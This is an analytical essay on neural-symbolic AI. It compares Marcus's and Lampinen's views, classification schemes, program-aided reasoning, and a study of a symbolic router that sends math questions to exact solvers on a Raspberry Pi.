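In 2023, OpenAI began letting its language models write Python programs and read the results, through a feature called Code Interpreter. Marcus (2025) argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that this makes the systems neural-symbolic by definition, because Python follows explicit rules. He says the leaders of deep learning had long opposed combining neural networks with symbols. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, told an audience in 2018 that doing so was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

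Marcus's main evidence is a graph from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4, showing scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Extra training brought smaller and smaller gains, but access to tools raised the score sharply. The graph is weak evidence about calculation, because many of the questions need specialist knowledge and xAI ran the test itself. Scientific American reported at the time that xAI's claimed score of 44.4 had not yet appeared on the exam's leaderboard.

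Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also count code interpreters as neural-symbolic. They argue that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable" because logical reasoning must hold under any change of names or symbols, and language models often fail on slight variations of familiar problems. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

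Lampinen agrees that tools help. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, he compares a model that uses an algebra program to a mathematician who does the same, and says that in both cases the symbol system is "not the intelligence itself". He also doubts that people are natural symbol processors. In his first study, people worked through a few examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules.

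Marcus and Lampinen can both be right about the same model, because Marcus classifies the whole system, including Python, whereas Lampinen asks which part does the thinking, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn did about the human mind.

### Where researchers draw the line

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a widely used classification with six patterns. Mättas and colleagues summarise them, and each has a match among mathematical systems:

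| Kautz's name | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic | A network turns symbols into other symbols | A language model that answers a sum in text |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network | Buchberger's algorithm with a network that picks the pairs |
| Neuro\|Symbolic | A network passes its output to a symbolic program | A language model writes a program and Python runs it |
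| Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro | Rules shape the network's training | Lample and Charton's transformer, trained on integrals that exact rules produced |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | A fixed set of symbols limits what the network can predict | A network that must choose from a list of family relations |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | The network contains symbolic steps | A language model with Sah's arithmetic circuits in its layers |

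Machine translation is the standard example of the first pattern, so a plain transformer that reads "47 × 86 =" and writes "4042" fits it too. Under this classification, nearly every system that does mathematics is neural-symbolic in some way, so the term does not distinguish a model that calculates by itself from one that calls a calculator.

Mättas and colleagues use a narrower definition. A hybrid must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, and it must use those operations in training or in producing the answer. Document lookup, chains of thought and ordinary tool calls do not qualify. A tool call does qualify if the model produces something like a program or a database query and an exact system executes or checks it.

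By that rule, a model that writes a Python program is neural-symbolic. A calculator call is a borderline case because "47*86" is both a tool call and a very short program. Marcus quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote that a language model with a code interpreter is neural-symbolic under "universally accepted definitions". The survey also classifies models with code interpreters as neural-symbolic, but its treatment of simpler tools shows that the definitions aren't universally accepted.

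### What the two sides expect

The two views lead to different expectations, although none of these labels changes what a system can do. Marcus wrote in 2025 that "pure LLMs can't reliably apply algorithms". Lampinen expects networks that practice an external procedure to learn a fallible approximation of it. The three frontier models in Mohsenvand's tests multiplied better than Marcus's statement suggests, apparently without a calculator, but their mistakes on very long sums fit both views.

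If a separate solver is unavoidable, as Belle and Marcus claim, even good models should keep needing one. If Lampinen is right, a solver should help less on tasks that a model has been trained on. GPT-5's results on the CLUTRR family puzzles fit Lampinen's view, since a symbolic engine helped greatly at minimal reasoning but made almost no difference at medium reasoning. However, those puzzles need at most ten relations. In a calculation with thousands of steps, even a tiny error rate per step adds up, so an exact program keeps its advantage.

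Marcus and Lampinen also disagree about where the symbolic part belongs. Marcus thinks that progress needs much closer integration than a "mere bolt-on", and that keeping a language model at the centre may be a mistake. Lampinen's account favours a general model that learns when to use a tool. Sutton agrees with Lampinen, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He is objecting to hand-written knowledge, so his objection hardly applies to a calculator. The general models that did well at the Olympiad and in Lean support Lampinen and Sutton, though experiments with much smaller models are evidence against their view.

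Marcus's position is hard to test in one respect. He writes that companies are building the use of code into their models "rather than learning it". This is only half true, because programmers wrote Python but the model learns from training when to use it and what code to write. In an earlier Noema essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he treated it as a major concession when Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, considered a role for symbol manipulation, "learned or otherwise". If learned symbol manipulation also supports Marcus's position, then almost any success at mathematics would, whatever the model's design.

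Developers often don't disclose enough to settle the question. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards general AI or merely a clever use of Lean and generated data in a field where programs can check the answers. OpenAI had not explained whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or worked back and forth with Lean. Testing the system in fields where programs can't check the answers would help show whether it is a step towards general AI or a clever use of these tools.

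### Writing a program instead of an answer

The most general way to give a language model exact arithmetic is to have it write a program that a computer then runs. Researchers call this program-aided reasoning, or Program-of-Thought. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) discusses a school-level problem that shows what this method can and cannot fix. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as many corns. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". How many corns and cannolis does he have altogether?

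A program for it could be:

```
cannolis = 40
corns = 2 * cannolis
bought_cannolis = 60
bought_corns = bought_cannolis - 40
print(cannolis + corns + bought_cannolis + bought_corns)
```

Python adds 40, 80, 60 and 20 and prints 200, the expected answer. The model has to identify each quantity and how it relates to the others, but it doesn't have to do the addition.

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, reasoned in words and answered 240. It took "the number of cannolis" to mean all 100 that Allan had after shopping, so it had him buy 60 corns. Its sums were right. If it had written a program, the fourth line would have been

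```
bought_corns = cannolis + bought_cannolis - 40
```

and Python would have printed 240 just as reliably. A second small model made the same choice. The sentence really is ambiguous, and Sadhu and colleagues seem to have slipped on it themselves. They explain the intended reading as 40 − 40 = 0 corns bought, but that gives a total of 180.

Models can also write programs in languages other than Python. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025), they write Prolog with a library that solves equations exactly over fractions, so a model can state how the quantities are related and let the engine find the unknown one. In one version of the prompt, the model must also break the task into numbered steps before writing code. Prolog is a classic symbolic reasoner and Python is a general programming language, a distinction Belle and Marcus make in their footnote. The choice of language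 makes no difference for Allan's shopping problem, because a program in either one would carry out the same four additions and subtractions and repeat the same misreading.

### Errors of calculation and errors of translation

A simple formula separates the two sources of error. Let s be the share of problems that a model sets up correctly, and c the share of those that it then calculates correctly. Ignoring lucky mistakes, its accuracy is

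A = s · c

An exact tool raises c to 1, so accuracy can rise at most to s, and a weak model gains more than a strong one. If s is 0.93, the tool raises accuracy from 56% to 93% when c is 0.60, but only from 92% to 93% when c is already 0.99.

In the Tower of Hanoi, nearly all the errors come from execution. The player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one ring at a time, without placing a larger ring on a smaller one. Eight rings take at least 255 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper that Marcus cites, models were not allowed to use code and failed at about eight rings. Even a model that gets 99% of moves right has only an 8% chance of completing 255 in a row. Models such as OpenAI's o3 performed much better when another group let them write code. The rule takes only a few lines of code, and a computer can repeat it without mistakes.

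By contrast, a calculator added little in a test on word problems with small numbers, because the arithmetic was easy once the model had set it up. Sadhu and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini the same 25 problems in several ways. It solved under a fifth of them when its answer was limited to 30 tokens, 24 when it had 512 tokens for written reasoning and no code, and 22 when it wrote Python programs. The difference between 22 and 24 could easily be chance, but having room to reason clearly helped.

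A tool can also lower s, because the model has to express the problem in a form the tool accepts. On 25 logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers, Phi-4-mini's Python programs were right only 16% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because many programs crashed or printed something other than yes or no. When the model instead chose from several ready-made solvers, it often failed to call the logic engine at all, and it garbled many of its calls to the algebra solver.

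Belle and Marcus describe the same two weaknesses, in translating word problems and using tools, but the tests they cite date from 2023. Newer evidence shows that both persist in small models. For example, the dialogue version of Sketchpad set up some word problems incorrectly even though its arithmetic was certified. Frontier models should make fewer such errors on school problems. On research problems, the equivalent risk is a formal statement that doesn't match what the mathematician meant.

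### Calculators inside the network

A transformer makes a tool call by writing text, whereas closer couplings connect the calculator to the model's internal vectors. Sah's arithmetic circuits, for instance, need no written call, so there is no expression that could be malformed. The rest of the network still has to send the right numbers to the circuit.

Reading the numbers correctly can be harder than calculating with them. Dhanraj uses an encoder to convert a language model's hidden state, the vectors inside its layers, into vectors with a symbolic structure that exact rules can work on. The system scored 93.1% on small arithmetic tasks, and 53.6% with a simpler encoder. Exact rules cannot correct an encoder's misreading, so the answer depends on a learned translation, as it does with a word problem.

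A written call has practical advantages over both designs. A reader can see that "47*68" swaps two digits of 47 × 86, but an error in an internal vector is much harder to spot. A developer can also replace a calculator with a full algebra system without changing the model's weights. Justifying the closer integration Marcus prefers would therefore take evidence that its benefits outweigh the loss of these advantages, and small arithmetic tasks do not provide it.

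### A router on a Raspberry Pi

A system can also make the decision outside the language model. Sadhu and colleagues built a router that sorts each question before it reaches the model. Arithmetic goes to an exact evaluator, algebra to SymPy and logic puzzles to a rule engine. Only word problems go to Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Everything runs without a graphics processor on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a very small computer.

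The router replaces each word or symbol in a question with one of 12 labels, so "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. Each category of question has its own finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the labels and then accepts or rejects the sequence. If no automaton accepts it, the router treats the question as a word problem. An algorithm called L\* learned the automata from answers about whether various label sequences belonged to a category, and checked the result against 40 labelled questions. Sorting a question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

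The test used 100 other questions, 25 from each category. Energy is in milliwatt-hours (mWh) per question.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All | Time per question | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini alone, 30 tokens | 48% | 40% | 53.3% | 8% | 37.3% | 8.6 s (median) | 75.0 |
| Phi-4-mini picks a solver | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% | 16.4 s | 75.0 |
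| Phi-4-mini writes a program | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% | 60.9 s | 94.7 |
| Router, 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% | 6.9 s | 33.1 |
| Router, 512 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 98.3% | about 34 s | 141.3 |

The 34-second figure is an estimate. In an almost identical version with hand-written routing rules, a word problem took about 137 seconds and the other questions took almost no time.

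Logic puzzles account for 21 of the 26 points by which the router leads program-writing. The router's rule engine was written for the kinds of sentence that appear in those puzzles, while the program-writing model had only Python. The version that picks a solver allows a fairer test of routing because it had access to the same solvers as the router. It averaged 77% on the three structured categories, against the router's 100%. It scored only 5% on word problems because it had to reply with a single call and had no room to reason.

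It is less clear that learning the router was worthwhile. Hand-written rules and a simple classifier based on the same kinds of feature also sorted all 100 questions correctly. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are easy to tell apart. The questions come from three published datasets, each with its own style, so a router can succeed by recognising the style. The test contains no questions like how to split a restaurant bill between people who ordered different things, which may need arithmetic, algebra and common sense together.

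The sample is also small. A perfect score on 25 questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 11%. Sadhu and colleagues ran each question three times, but this did not increase the number of different questions tested. The test is good evidence that a very small model should not do arithmetic itself when a program can recognise the question, but it is poor evidence about frontier models, which make far fewer errors in choosing tools and in calculating.

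### Accuracy, delay, energy and breadth

Each arrangement leaves a different source of error and covers a different range of problems:

| Arrangement | Remaining errors | Main cost | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in text | Setup and calculation | Long answers | Anything it can work through in words |
| Model writes a program | Setup and faulty code | Writing the program | Anything it can express in code |
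| Model picks a solver | Setup, missed calls and malformed calls | A model call for every question | Whatever the solvers handle |
| Fixed router | Wrong category, and the model's errors on word problems | Almost none for recognised questions | Familiar formats, plus whatever the model can do |
| Circuit inside the model | Wrong numbers reaching the circuit | Extra computation in the layers | A few operations on numbers of limited length |

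The exact calculation takes almost no time or energy. On the Raspberry Pi, the solvers took 1 to 11 milliseconds, while the model alone took about 6 seconds each to answer arithmetic questions and got half of them wrong. Generating text accounts for nearly all of the delay and energy use in the other arrangements. A router could therefore save a lot of time and energy on a device that mostly receives plain sums.

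Sadhu and colleagues report that the router is 8.8 times faster than program-writing and uses 2.8 times less energy, but those figures come from the 30-token setting, which solved 12% of the word problems. In the setting that scored 98.3%, the router used about one and a half times as much energy as program-writing. The measurements are also rough. The version with hand-written routing used the same model, solvers and token limit, yet it consumed 211.1 mWh per question instead of 141.3.

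Routing a wide range of questions usually needs a model call. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) has a language model do the routing, using a prompt that describes three levels of reasoning. Simple judgements stay mostly with the model, while tasks with numerical or relational constraints make heavy use of Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. A language model can classify a question phrased in an unfamiliar way, which an automaton with 12 labels may not be able to do. On a Raspberry Pi, though, this decision would take seconds instead of a fraction of a millisecond.

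The same trade-off is more extreme in robotics. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 experiment at Tufts University in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The hybrid used a network for perception and a symbolic planner to choose the moves. With three blocks, it succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best general model that controls a robot directly, and it used nearly a hundred times less energy. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the general models in none. But Marcus points out that the hybrid's designers built it for this purpose, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each new task requires.
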